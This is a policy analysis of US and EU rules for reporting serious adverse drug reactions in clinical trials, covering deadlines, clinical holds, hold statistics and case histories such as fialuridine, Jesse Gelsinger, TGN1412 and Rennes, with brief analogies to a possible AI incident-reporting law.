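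Suppose the blood-pressure trial is running in France and the United States, so both sets of rules apply. On day 0, the doctor in Lyon reports that a man is in hospital with hepatitis, though his life is not in danger. She suspects the tablet, and the sponsor's documents list only raised liver enzymes. The sponsor orders tests for viruses, which come back negative on day 10, and its safety doctor then concludes that the case is reportable.

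| Reading of the rules | Day the clock starts | Last day to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | 0 | 15 |
| US regulation, read literally | 10 | 25 |
| US regulation, as the FDA explained it in 2010 | 0 | 15 |

In the EU, the sponsor gains nothing by waiting for the virus tests, because it has been aware of the suspected reaction since day 0 and cannot overrule the doctor. In the United States, the 15 days run from when the sponsor "determines" that the case qualifies. WCG, a clinical trial services company, also counts from the determination in its summary of the FDA's final guidance of December 2025. An older FDA text of the rule counted from the sponsor's "initial receipt of the information", so the US and EU periods once had much the same starting point.

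The FDA's 2010 explanation and the eCFR text both limit how far a US sponsor can exploit the later start. The eCFR text requires the sponsor to "promptly investigate" what it receives, so an inspector can compare the date of the doctor's message with the date of the report and ask what happened in between. A sponsor could explain that it was waiting for virus tests, although the FDA might not accept that, but it would have no explanation for leaving the file unopened for ten days.

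These limits still depend on someone judging what "promptly" means in each case, whereas the EU's deadline runs from the date the information arrived. But the EU rule has its own weakness, because under Annex III the clock starts when the sponsor has received certain minimum information, including an assessment of causation. If the doctor in Lyon had given no opinion until day 4, the sponsor could have argued that its deadline was day 19. The guidance on events of unknown cause makes that argument harder, but it sets no fixed deadline for obtaining the doctor's opinion.

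### The proposed Biotech Act

In 2025 the Commission proposed a European Biotech Act that would amend the clinical trials regulation. Its only change to Chapter VII would be a new paragraph in Article 41 requiring simpler reporting of adverse events in trials that add little risk beyond that of ordinary treatment. The sponsor would have to justify the simplification in the protocol. Commission guidance already permits simpler reporting in low-intervention trials, so the act would mainly make an existing option mandatory.

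The proposal does not change the SUSAR deadlines, the database, the shared assessment or Annex III. It would, however, let the Commission set up time-limited "regulatory sandboxes" for testing innovative trial methods, in which the safety reporting rules could differ for particular trials. The act was still a proposal on 1 June 2026, the date of the cover note to the accompanying staff document, the European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2026). In July, the Spanish biotechnology association AseBio published *Biotech Act I* (2026), an analysis of amendments to the text.

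### The two regimes compared

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator tells sponsor | Immediately | Within 24 hours, unless the protocol exempts the event |
| Fatal or life-threatening case | 7 days from first receipt | 7 days from awareness; 8 more to complete the report |
| Other serious, unexpected case | 15 days from the sponsor's determination | 15 days from awareness |
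| Final say on causation | Sponsor | Sponsor can upgrade the investigator's view but not downgrade it |
| List of expected reactions | Brochure, which the sponsor updates | Separate list; changes need authorisation |
| Recipients of the full report | FDA and all participating investigators | EudraVigilance, then the member states concerned |
| Evidence from other trials | Significant findings from any study | SUSARs from trials of the same substance by the sponsor, sister companies and formal partners |
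| Assessment | FDA | One country per substance if at least two have authorised trials |

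## How can regulators watch a trial without stopping it?

A safety report does not itself stop a trial. Someone has to decide to change or halt it, and that decision has its own legal grounds and time limits. Other rules make it fairly easy to start a trial, protect sponsors from some consequences of reporting, and give regulators more ways to follow the results.

### Starting when the regulator does not object

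A US trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the IND, or sooner if the agency allows it, under section 312.40 in the eCFR. The trial needs approval from an ethics committee, but it does not need a favourable decision from the FDA. It can go ahead unless the agency has imposed a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends a running one.

An overworked reviewer therefore can't delay a trial beyond 30 days by leaving the application unread. To delay it longer, the agency has to find a ground for a hold and explain it. The drawback is that a trial may start after 30 days even if no one has examined the application closely.

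Later changes to the protocol, such as a higher dose, involve no FDA waiting period, but in practice the lack of a reply still causes delay. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan by the US health department (HHS) to speed up early trials, describes amendments as a common source of delay and uncertainty "even when sponsors are not required to wait for agency feedback". The FDA now plans an online tracker that will show a sponsor when reviewers have looked at an amendment and decided to take no action.

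EU sponsors need authorisation to run a trial, but the authorities must meet deadlines. Under Articles 5 to 8 of the clinical trials regulation, a sponsor files one application for all the countries where it wants to run the trial, and one of those countries leads the scientific assessment. The lead country has 10 days to check that the application is complete and 45 days to assess it. During the same 45 days, each country examines matters such as consent forms and the suitability of its hospitals. Each country then has 5 days to notify the sponsor of its decision, so the process takes up to 60 days. Questions to the sponsor can add 31 days, and for gene therapies and certain other biological drugs, the lead country can take another 50 days to consult experts.

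If a country misses the 5-day deadline, the lead country's conclusion counts as its decision, so a trial that the lead country found acceptable can go ahead there. In Europe, a trial can go ahead without a country's own decision only after another country has assessed the science. In the United States, a trial can start even if the FDA has reached no conclusion.

### What happens after a report

According to the eCFR text, sponsors ordinarily respond to a worrying finding by changing the trial's documents. In the imaginary blood-pressure trial, the sponsor might exclude people with liver disease. It would also tell the participants about the liver failure so they could decide whether to stay.

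The FDA can write to the sponsor at any time about shortcomings in the IND or a need for more data. Unless the FDA also orders a hold, these comments are only advice under section 312.41, and the sponsor does not have to change the trial or even respond. Reviewers can therefore raise a doubt before they are sure of it, without suspending the trial.

The FDA has stronger powers to obtain information. A sponsor has at most 15 days to send any data the agency requests after a safety report, and the agency can inspect, copy and verify the sponsor's trial records at reasonable times. It has similar access to investigators' records, although investigators can normally withhold patients' names. If an investigator fails to keep these records or make them available, the sponsor must stop sending that investigator the drug. The agency can therefore check, while patients continue their treatment, whether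 a company reported everything it received.

### Powers to change, pause or end a trial

The strongest measures are available both to regulators and to the people running the trial.

| Measure | Who takes it | Main ground | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold (US) | FDA | Unreasonable and significant risk to participants, or too little information to assess the risk | FDA gives written reasons within 30 days |
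| Termination of the IND (US) | FDA | The same risk, untrue statements, or failure to report | Sponsor has 30 days to respond, unless the danger is immediate |
| Discontinuation (US) | Sponsor | Sponsor determines that the drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk | At most 5 working days after deciding that the trial should end |
| Urgent safety measure (EU) | Sponsor and investigator | Unexpected event likely to seriously affect the balance of benefit and risk | Sponsor notifies the countries concerned within 7 days |
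| Corrective measure (EU) | Each member state | Justified grounds for thinking that the trial no longer meets the regulation | Sponsor or investigator normally has 7 days to give an opinion first |

#### Clinical holds

Section 312.42 also allows the FDA to impose a hold if the investigators are not qualified or if the brochure is misleading or materially incomplete. In Phases 2 and 3, the agency may also stop a study whose design is clearly deficient for its purpose. The agency wrote the procedure into its regulations in 1987. Several commenters supported this, but others objected to the criteria, according to FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*.

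Before imposing a clinical hold, the FDA must try to resolve the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. It can impose the hold by telephone. During the hold, no new patients may start the drug, and those already taking it should stop unless the FDA permits them to continue for their safety.

To have the hold lifted, the sponsor must address every issue in the order. An amendment to the drug law then requires the FDA to reply in writing within 30 days. Although the agency's silence lets a trial go ahead when no one has identified a problem, it does not lift a hold. Even if the FDA misses the deadline, the trial cannot resume until the agency tells the sponsor that it may.

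A hold can also be partial, as FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* (2000) explains. MacroGenics was testing lorigerlimab in women with gynaecological cancers when four patients had serious safety events, including one treatment-related death. The company voluntarily paused enrolment and told the FDA, which then imposed a partial hold, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers*. MacroGenics could not enrol new patients, but women already in the study could keep taking the drug.

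The FDA also stopped enrolment in a trial of another cancer drug, emavusertib, and asked for more data on a toxic effect and on how the company had chosen its dose. OncLive's *FDA Places Partial Clinical Hold on Study Evaluating Emavusertib* reports that patients who were benefiting could continue at no more than 300 mg twice a day. In both cases the FDA limited how many people faced the risk without taking a possibly useful drug away from seriously ill patients.

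#### Termination and the duty to stop

Termination ends every trial under the IND, and the sponsor must recall or otherwise dispose of the unused drug. The FDA generally tries discussion or a hold first, then proposes termination and gives the sponsor 30 days to correct the problem or explain. If the agency rejects the explanation, the sponsor can ask for a hearing. When the danger to health is immediate and substantial, the FDA must terminate at once and offer the hearing afterwards.

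The FDA can also enforce the reporting duty by proposing to end a programme if the sponsor failed to investigate and report serious, unexpected reactions promptly, filed an inaccurate annual report, or omitted material information that the rules require. A company that hides a reaction to avoid trouble in one trial may therefore lose permission for all the trials under that IND.

If the sponsor determines that the drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, it must stop the trial without waiting for an order, then inform the FDA, the ethics committees and every investigator who ever took part. The five working days run from the sponsor's own determination that the trial should end, so a slow decision postpones the deadline. The 15-day reporting limit has the same weakness. The FDA can impose a hold in the meantime, but only if it knows enough about the danger, which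 is one reason to require reports before the sponsor has decided.

#### Measures in the EU

Article 54 of the EU regulation requires the sponsor and the investigator to protect participants first and notify the authorities afterwards. An investigator who sees an unexpected and dangerous reaction can stop giving the drug without asking permission. If the sponsor halts the whole trial because the balance of benefit and risk has changed, Article 38 requires a new authorisation before the trial can restart.

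Under Article 77, a member state can suspend a trial, revoke its authorisation or require the sponsor to modify it. It can do so only on its own territory, so France could suspend a trial that continues in Spain. France could consult the other countries concerned before suspending the trial, and would have to inform them immediately afterwards.

### How often the FDA imposes holds

FDA researchers followed the 1,410 initial applications that the agency's drug centre received in fiscal year 2013. The agency placed 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold during the first 30 days, and more than half of those became active within a year of the hold. According to FDA's *How do clinical holds impact drug development programs?*, an interview about the study, the researchers began it because people concerned with rare diseases thought drug development was too slow. The researchers found no substantial difference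 between rare and common diseases, or between commercial and research sponsors.

Reviewers most often cited problems with how the sponsor made and tested the drug, such as its quality controls. Clinical problems came second and animal toxicology third. The proposed trials had not yet begun, so most of these holds did not result from harm to anyone in those trials.

Cancer drugs show a similar pattern. Awesome Capital's blog post *Is FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer* (2024) cites an FDA analysis of 956 products with applications from 2014 to 2017. The agency placed 75 of them on hold, two thirds of those before a Phase 1 study had started. Only about 25 products, or fewer than 3 in 100 of all those analyzed, were put on hold later.

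Newer counts are higher, but they are hard to compare. Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023) reports a Wall Street Journal finding that the FDA imposed an average of 664 holds a year from 2017 to 2021, up from 557 in the previous five years, and 747 in 2022 by mid-December. Part of the rise reflects a growing number of trials. According to Awesome Capital, the Journal also found that holds rose 66% between 2014 and 2021 while applications rose 43%. On those figures, holds per application rose by about 16%.

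FDA's drug centre alone imposed 380 holds in fiscal year 2022, its highest total in 12 years, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises*. FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic INDs with Activity* lists 14,870 INDs with activity at that centre in 2024. If the number was similar in 2022, there was about one hold for every 39 active INDs. This estimate is rough because one IND can receive several holds.

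Holds have instead become less common at the FDA centre that oversees vaccines, gene therapies and other biological products. RAPS's *Convergence* reports that 26% of INDs there were on hold in fiscal year 2021, 22% in 2022, 13% in 2023 and 8.4% by the third quarter of 2024. It attributes part of the fall to staff training. The FDA has also offered sponsors of new biological products early meetings since 2018. Sponsors can apparently avoid many holds if they learn beforehand what reviewers want.

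These counts show that holds are uncommon among active INDs and that many come before the first dose, when the sponsor has no reactions from that trial to report. None of the counts measures how often a safety report led to a hold.

### Liability and confidentiality

A company might hesitate to report a death if a plaintiff's lawyer could present the report as a confession. Under section 312.32(e), a safety report, or the FDA's release of one, does not necessarily mean that the sponsor or the FDA has concluded that the drug caused the harm, and the sponsor may deny that the report is an admission. This rule is consistent with the threshold for reporting, which is well short of proof. It does not prevent a patient from suing over the harm itself.

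Confidentiality removes another reason for companies not to report safety problems. The FDA does not disclose that an IND exists unless someone has already made it public or acknowledged it, and it applies the confidentiality rules for drug applications to the contents. A competitor therefore can't use the FDA's files to find out which compounds a company is testing or what went wrong. However, anyone who has received an investigational drug can ask the FDA for a copy of any safety report about its use in them.

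Secrecy also has drawbacks. Information about holds comes from sponsors' own disclosures, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*. Outsiders may therefore hear about a hold at a company that needs to inform its investors, but not about one at a small private firm. Another company working on a similar drug may then repeat a mistake that FDA reviewers have already seen. Similarly, in its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the FDA asked Congress for explicit authority to disclose the safety and efficacy deficiencies it identifies in letters rejecting applications to sell a drug, partly so that other companies could avoid them.

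Much about a trial is nevertheless public. ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government database, shows which disease a study concerns, where it takes place and whether it is recruiting. US law requires sponsors to register most drug trials beyond Phase 1 within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. They must normally post results, including a table of serious adverse events, within a year of collecting the main data, but can delay this if the drug is not yet approved. In the EU, Article 81 makes the trial database public by default, with exceptions that include personal data and commercially confidential information.

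The public can find out that a trial exists and, later, how many participants came to harm. The regulator receives individual reports while the trial is running. An AI reporting law could similarly require prompt, confidential reports to an authority and a public summary later.

### Annual reports and monitoring committees

Rapid reports leave out many adverse events, and the annual report covers some of them. Under section 312.33, US sponsors must file it within 60 days of the anniversary of the IND taking effect. It summarises the most frequent and most serious adverse experiences, as well as all the year's safety reports.

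The sponsor must also list every participant who died, with the cause of death, and everyone who dropped out in association with an adverse experience, "whether or not thought to be drug related". An FDA reviewer can compare this list with the rapid reports and ask why the sponsor did not report a particular death. The check is slow because a death just after one anniversary may not appear in an annual report for 14 months.

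The European Union requires the sponsor of a drug trial to submit an annual safety report on the drug, and one report may cover several trials. The report contains only aggregate and anonymised data, and reaches the countries concerned through the EudraVigilance database. The sponsor must report from the first authorisation of a trial until its last trial of the drug has ended.

Annual totals still don't solve the problem of blinding. If 12 patients have had heart attacks, it matters whether 6 were taking the drug and 6 the dummy pill, or 11 and 1. Many large trials therefore have an independent data monitoring committee, made up of doctors and statisticians who do not run the trial. The committee periodically compares the two groups' results and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the study. The investigators remain blinded, so the committee can check safety without spoiling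 the experiment.

US drug regulations require a data monitoring committee only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. In other trials, sponsors set one up by choice, at an ethics committee's request, or because a funder requires it. Since 1998, the National Institutes of Health has had a monitoring policy for the research it funds, and HHS reports that an update is under way. Sponsors usually choose and pay the members and are not bound by the committee's advice, so its independence depends on whether members will give unwelcome advice and whether the sponsor will follow it.

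### The complaint that the system is too slow

Critics say the US system drives research abroad, even though most trials can start after 30 days. In April 2026 Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said that going from a sponsor's request for an early meeting to permission to start a trial took an average of about 380 days in the United States and 220 in China, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology argues that faster and cheaper early trials help Chinese companies attract investors by showing sooner that a drug works.

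That month the FDA asked Congress for a "Clinical Trial Notification Pathway" as an alternative to the IND process, which it called burdensome. The pathway would be optional and cover certain Phase 1 trials for which existing preclinical data and validated non-animal methods could meet the safety standard. According to RAPS's *FDA budget proposal*, the FDA argued that the pathway would particularly help small biotechnology firms, and that the barriers they face had "fueled the increase" in early research in China and Australia. BioSpace's *FDA's 2027 budget proposes permanent rare disease vouchers, easier entry to clinic* noted that details of the pathway "remain sparse".

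Supporters point to Australia's Clinical Trial Notification scheme. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *HHS Budget Hearings Offer Rare Opportunity to Reform FDA* explains that local ethics committees and the institutions running the trial review the science and the ethics, while the national regulator has a largely administrative role at the outset. HHS reports that regulatory approval there takes as little as 21 to 28 days and that trials can begin within 70 days of the final protocol. The FDA Group's *House Appropriators Tell FDA to Accelerate its IND Sign-Off* reports that members of the House of Representatives who set the FDA's budget have encouraged the agency to test a similar arrangement, in which ethics boards at academic medical centres would review lower-risk applications.

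The best reply comes from HHS's own account of the delays, which describes the 30-day wait as comparable to those in China and Australia. HHS puts the average time from the meeting request to the *submission* of the IND at 380 days, whereas Makary's figure, as Cooley reports it, runs to permission to start. If HHS is right, the average sponsor spends more than a year preparing before the 30 days begin. Ethics review and contract negotiations can then add up to 13 months before the first patient enrols. Even without that later delay, the FDA's wait would make up only about 7% of the time between the meeting request and the start of the trial.

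Critics can argue that the FDA also causes much of the earlier delay. HHS concedes that the agency has not clearly communicated what it requires for a first trial in people, so sponsors run months of unnecessary studies to be safe. A company that fears a hold may delay itself by far more than 30 days. This mainly supports making the requirements clearer. HHS estimates that asking only for the data a Phase 1 trial needs could save sponsors 6 to 12 months. Removing the 30-day wait would not save that time if companies still had to guess what the ethics boards wanted.

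HHS also plans a pilot programme in which research institutions would help sponsors prepare their applications and the FDA would review parts of them before formal submission. The FDA would still make the final decision. *HHS Operation Trialblazer* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that the time saved may be limited, because working with such an institution could lengthen the preparation.

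Almost all of this dispute is about the period before the first dose. Australia has moved most of the initial review away from its national regulator, but sponsors must still report suspected unexpected serious reactions to that regulator, within 7 days if fatal or life-threatening and within 15 days otherwise. A country can therefore relax its checks before a trial while requiring sponsors to report harm during it.

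## Have trial safety reports given warning in time?

Safety reports have a mixed record. Before two of the best-known trial disasters, doctors had seen harm that might have been a warning. In a 1993 hepatitis trial, they had attributed the harm to other causes, and in a 1999 gene therapy trial, they had not reported it as required. In two later trials, in London and Rennes, volunteers fell ill too quickly for a report to a regulator to protect them. Trials that a warning stopped in time are harder to find because they rarely lead to a public inquiry.

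### Fialuridine: deaths explained one at a time

Fialuridine was an experimental drug for hepatitis B, a viral infection that can destroy the liver. In spring 1993, doctors at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began giving it to 15 patients in a trial planned to last 24 weeks. Eli Lilly sponsored the trial and Jay Hoofnagle, a liver specialist, led it. Nobody in earlier trials had taken the drug for more than four weeks at a stretch.

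For two months the side effects were mild and virus levels fell. In the 13th week one patient was hospitalised with liver failure and a dangerous build-up of lactic acid in the blood. The investigators stopped the trial the next day, 26 June, but the damage continued after patients stopped taking the drug. *Hepatic Failure and Lactic Acidosis Due to Fialuridine (FIAU)* (McKenzie, Fried and colleagues, 1995) reports that seven patients had severe liver toxicity, of whom five died and two survived after liver transplants.

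Doctors had already given fialuridine, or a compound that the body turns into it, to 79 people in three trials, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), which the US health department commissioned after the deaths.

| Patients in the earlier trial | Number | Treatment | Deaths within six months of the last dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with HIV and cytomegalovirus, another viral infection | 12 | The related compound, for about four weeks | 4 |
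| People with HIV, most of whom also had hepatitis B | 43 | Fialuridine for two weeks; four people took a second course | 3 |
| People with hepatitis B but not HIV | 24 | Fialuridine for four weeks | 1 |

Three of the eight deaths were due to HIV complications that did not involve the liver. The other five involved the liver or the pancreas, and in each case the investigators who knew of the death had another explanation. One man with liver failure had three kinds of viral hepatitis. Another died of an inflamed pancreas while taking an HIV drug known to cause that condition.

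The last of the five, a 59-year-old man known as patient 4D, died in January 1993, four months after his final dose and two months after a gallbladder operation. A biopsy during the operation had shown little change in his liver, so his doctors blamed the surgery. The Institute of Medicine later identified him as the first clear victim of fialuridine.

Lilly described his death in the investigator brochure as a complication of surgery, and staff discussed it with every patient who joined the 1993 trial. According to the National Academies' *Oclassen Clinical Trial R91-001-10 (NIH Protocol 91-DK-AI-213)*, a chapter of the same review, the investigators also went through all five deaths with the FDA in April 1993, and the agency let the new trial go ahead.

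#### Two inquiries, two conclusions

An FDA task force reported in November 1993 that it had found ten cases of possible liver or pancreas damage in the earlier trials, including the five deaths, and that the investigators and sponsors had not attributed any of them to the drug. The illness could mimic the drug's effects, and harm that appeared months later was easy to blame on something more recent. Nobody had written down beforehand how many deaths to expect. The doctors seemed to have considered each case separately, and the rules at the time did not require the sponsor to analyse them together.

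The task force wanted sponsors to report all serious events every six months, whatever the apparent cause. Sponsors would assume that the drug was responsible and then try to refute that assumption.

The Institute of Medicine committee rejected this approach. If sponsors blamed every death on the drug, it argued, treatments for cancer or AIDS would look lethal because their patients are so ill. It also objected that the task force counted 24 of the 79 patients as having liver damage because their liver enzyme levels had at some point more than tripled. Enzymes also rise when the body clears hepatitis B, so the investigators and the FDA's own antiviral reviewers had read the increase as a sign of success. In the patients who died in 1993, enzyme levels had barely changed. Stopping the drug because of the earlier enzyme results would have saved lives, but the reasoning would have been mistaken.

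In early 1993 Lilly gave fialuridine to 16 healthy people, and two of them had sharp rises in liver enzymes after two small doses. Because these volunteers were healthy, the rises are harder to explain as success against the virus. Some critics thought the results should have stopped every fialuridine trial. The Institute of Medicine disagreed, because neither volunteer had symptoms and sicker patients had apparently tolerated at least ten times as much of the drug. A new test of blood samples from the same study later showed that the drug's half-life, the time the body takes to clear half of it, was 28 to 30 hours, while an older test had put it at one to four. But the new test was not ready until mid-June, when some patients in the NIH trial were already too unwell to continue the drug.

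The committee also tested whether comparing actual with expected deaths would have raised an alarm. It assumed death rates of 10 to 20% a year for patients with HIV and 2 to 4% for other patients. Only the 1993 trial stood out, and all its deaths came after the investigators had stopped it. The committee concluded that the FDA's proposals would probably not have prevented the disaster.

That result depends partly on which patients are grouped together. According to the committee's summary, all three deaths in the second trial were among the four people who took a second course. Even at a death rate of 20% a year, the chance of three or more deaths among four people in six months is about 0.4%. This figure overstates the evidence, because the group was chosen after the deaths and the committee's case notes clearly describe a second course for only two of the three people who died. But an analyst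 who looked at repeat treatment in early 1993 would have had reason to ask questions before giving the drug to people who had already taken it. In the last trial, 11 of the 15 patients had taken it before.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, went further than either inquiry and argued that both the animal studies and the early trials had shown clear signs of toxicity. The task force and the committee both concluded that the animal studies had given no such warning.

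#### Late reports

Some reports were also late. The FDA learned of one patient's death only a year after it happened, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Faults Drug Testers in Patient-Death Probe* (1994). The agency accused Hoofnagle of failing to immediately report serious, unexpected events by telephone. In May 1994, it sent warning letters to four scientists and two companies, with each letter listing between 5 and 25 violations.

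Several of the most serious charges concerned the rises in liver enzymes, which the FDA's compliance office thought the investigators should have reported in writing within ten days. The National Academies' *Ancillary Issues Raised During The Period Following The H3x-Mc-Pppc Trial* points out that the compliance office contradicted the FDA's antiviral reviewers, who had followed the trials closely. The reviewers sometimes learned of a death late, but still well before the next trial began. Faster reports would therefore have gone to reviewers who already shared the investigators' interpretation.

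Both inquiries agreed that sponsors should report harm cumulatively. The committee wanted the cumulative list to include serious events that the sponsor considered expected or unrelated to the drug, with its explanation for each. The Pharma Letter's *New US FDA rules on reporting adverse events* describes the plans the FDA announced for more frequent and complete reporting. The aggregate analysis in today's US rule addresses the same weakness.

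### Jesse Gelsinger: reports that nobody sent

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a rare disorder in which the liver cannot process ammonia properly. In 1999 he joined a Phase 1 trial at the University of Pennsylvania that used a disabled virus to carry a working gene into the liver. The trial had six dose levels, with three or four people at each. Gelsinger was the eighteenth participant and the second to receive the highest dose.

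He received the infusion on 13 September. Within about 18 hours he was confused and jaundiced, which had not happened to any earlier participant. He died on 17 September of an overwhelming immune reaction to the virus.

Inspectors then found warnings that the researchers had not passed on. Steinbrook reports in *The Gelsinger Case* that earlier participants had developed "Grade III" (severe) liver toxicity. The protocol required the researchers to put the study on hold when this happened, but they neither did so nor notified the FDA immediately. They also did not promptly tell the FDA that monkeys given a higher dose of the virus had suffered liver failure and uncontrolled clotting, and that some had died. Gelsinger's liver was working too poorly on the day of the infusion for him to qualify for the trial.

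The university maintained that nobody could have foreseen Gelsinger's death. The monkeys that died had received more than 15 times his dose for their weight, and monkeys given his dose had only minor liver effects. The earlier participants' reactions had not been life-threatening. Still, the case for prompt reporting is stronger here than in the fialuridine trials, because the protocol already specified which result should halt the study, and the researchers did not have to work out what the reactions meant. If they had followed the protocol, Gelsinger would have received the infusion only if someone had first reviewed the evidence and decided to continue.

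#### The 691 reports

Gene therapy researchers at institutions with NIH funding also had to report serious events to the NIH. After Gelsinger's death, the NIH and the FDA both reminded researchers of their duties, and many reports followed. The Washington Post obtained the figures through a freedom of information request and published them on 31 January 2000, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Twenty Years Later, What Have We Learned from Jesse Gelsinger’s Death?*. Researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events, or about 6%, over seven years, according to the history of science magazine Distillations. California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY* reports that the other 652 were new to the NIH.

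The NIH wanted immediate reports of any serious event, whatever its cause, while the FDA's rule on rapid reports was much narrower, so these figures do not mean that researchers broke the FDA's rules 652 times. Many participants had advanced diseases, and some would have died even if they had not received gene therapy. NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), the findings of a working group set up after Gelsinger's death, says some members thought that having to report to both agencies confused researchers and did little for safety.

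The majority nevertheless wanted the NIH to keep receiving reports directly, because the FDA generally could not publish what sponsors sent it in confidence. They proposed that the two agencies agree on the same criteria and deadlines, and that an expert group look for patterns across all the trials.

Some of the missing reports involved deaths. The NIH learned that researchers at another medical centre had suspended a trial in June 1999, three months before Gelsinger's death, after three of the first six participants died. They were terminally ill cancer patients, so the treatment may not have caused their deaths. The NIH also learned late of two deaths in trials of a gene meant to grow new blood vessels, and the FDA halted those trials in 2000.

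The FDA closed all the clinical trials at the institute that ran Gelsinger's trial in January 2000. In 2005 the University of Pennsylvania agreed to pay $517,496 and a partner hospital in Washington $514,622 to settle federal civil claims, without accepting the government's allegations. James Wilson, the trial's sponsor, accepted restrictions on his human research until 2010. The agencies increased their inspections and in 2004 opened a shared database where gene therapy researchers could report harm.

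The reporting duty had existed throughout, but for years nobody seems to have paid much attention to whether people complied promptly. An authority that waits for reports cannot easily tell whether a field is safe or people are not reporting, unless it also inspects records.

### London, 2006: six men within about an hour

On 13 March 2006, a research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave an antibody called TGN1412 to people for the first time. Its German developer, TeGenero, hoped to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases with it. Eight healthy men received infusions, six of the antibody and two of a placebo. The staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart.

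All six men who received the antibody had a severe immune reaction within 90 minutes of their infusions, and within a day they were critically ill with failing organs. All survived, though one lost parts of his fingers and toes. Relative to body weight, their dose was 1/500 of one that monkeys had tolerated without apparent harm.

The sponsor had no earlier participant's illness to report. Even an instant report about the first man would have come too late, because the others had received the antibody before his reaction showed that it was dangerous. A longer wait between dosing the first man and the second could have protected the other five.

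The British government's Expert Scientific Group, chaired by the physician Gordon Duff, recommended such gaps in its final report that year. It also recommended that developers base the first dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people, rather than mainly on what animals could tolerate. European guidance on first trials in people included both recommendations in 2007.

The group also asked regulators to share safety information from first-in-human trials more quickly. A report could not have helped the men in London, but anyone developing a similar antibody could learn of the danger from their case.

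### Rennes, 2016: one night between two doses

Ten years later, the Portuguese company Bial was testing BIA 10-2474, a drug that affects the body's own cannabis-like chemicals, at the French firm Biotrial's research centre in Rennes. More than 80 healthy volunteers had taken lower or single doses without serious harm. On 6 January 2016, six men began taking 50 mg a day, the highest repeated dose so far.

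One of the men fell ill on the evening of 10 January, after his fifth dose, and went to hospital. The next morning, staff gave the other five their sixth dose. The first man's condition worsened that day, and Biotrial stopped dosing. He died on 17 January, and several of the others developed neurological symptoms.

Biotrial informed the French medicines agency on 14 January. IGAS, the government inspectorate that investigated the case, said the company should have done so at once. It also found that Biotrial had not asked closely enough about the sick man before the morning dose, and had not told the other volunteers about him, which would have let them decide whether to continue.

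Reporting within four days would have met the ordinary seven-day limit for a life-threatening reaction. But the authorities need to know immediately when a trial stops for safety reasons, in case the same drug is in use elsewhere. The delay in Rennes did not cause the sixth dose, which staff had given three days before the report. Only a few hours separated the man's admission to hospital from the morning dose, so protecting the other volunteers depended on the research centre pausing the trial on its own initiative. Even that might not have spared them, because they had already taken the drug for five days.

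In 2017, the European Medicines Agency revised its guidance on early trials to cover studies that combine several stages in one protocol, as the Rennes trial did. The agency now asks sponsors to define in advance the conditions for stopping dosing.

### Trials that a warning changed

A warning probably saved lives during the fialuridine disaster. Lilly was running a second trial of the drug in Texas and Massachusetts, in which it planned to treat 36 people for 90 days. According to the National Academies, Lilly stopped that trial on 26 June 1993, as soon as it heard what had happened at the NIH. Only five people had started treatment, none for more than 55 days. At the NIH, the drug poisoned seven of the ten patients who took it for more than two months. The review attributed nerve damage in one of Lilly's five patients to fialuridine, but none of the five developed liver failure.

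Information about patient 4D also helped, even though his doctors had misjudged the cause of his death. The NIH investigators remembered his unusual symptoms and halted the trial within 12 hours of recognising them in a second patient. A reporting rule that covered only events already linked to the drug would have excluded his case. In both cases the warning passed quickly between people working on the same drug, and the review does not attribute it to a formal rapid report to the FDA.

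In October 2025, Intellia Therapeutics was running two late-stage trials of nex-z, a gene-editing treatment for a disease in which a faulty protein builds up in the heart and nerves. On 24 October the company learned that a patient treated on 30 September had signs of severe liver damage. It paused dosing in both trials, and the FDA placed them on clinical hold on 29 October. The patient died in early November. In January 2026 the FDA allowed the smaller trial to resume with closer monitoring of the liver.

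Intellia paused the trials before the FDA acted, because the patient's test results met a stopping rule in the protocol. MacroGenics also stopped enrolling patients in its cancer trial before the FDA imposed the partial hold described earlier. In such cases, the stopping rule is the immediate protection for patients. Telling the FDA adds a second judgement, because the company can no longer decide alone when it is safe to restart.

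Nobody knows how many people these reports protect. If a sponsor excludes patients with poor liver function after an early warning, no one can identify the participant who would otherwise have died. It is equally hard to tell when a company has abandoned a useful drug because of a death the drug did not cause. Published cases are a skewed sample because disasters attract inquiries, while a prompt protocol change may stay in the FDA's confidential files. The agency could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many holds and protocol changes followed a safety report.

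## Does mandatory reporting bury regulators in useless reports?

Mandatory reporting has come close to burying the FDA in useless reports from US cancer trials. When FDA staff checked a sample of rapid reports from 2015, they judged only about one in seven informative. Most of the rest did not meet the legal criteria for a rapid report, so sponsors were sending much more than the rule required. The FDA had rewritten the rule in 2010 partly to prevent this, and it was still revising its advice to sponsors in December 2025.

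### Why sponsors report too much

A sponsor that fails to report a reportable death risks an inspection, a lawsuit or the loss of its IND, while one that reports a death the drug did not cause loses only some staff time. Suppose, for illustration, that preparing a report costs a company $1,000 and failing to send a required one costs it $1 million on average. The company then does best to report any case with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being reportable. The FDA asks for some positive evidence that the drug was the cause, which is a far higher threshold. A law on AI incidents that penalised only omissions would give developers the same incentive to over-report.

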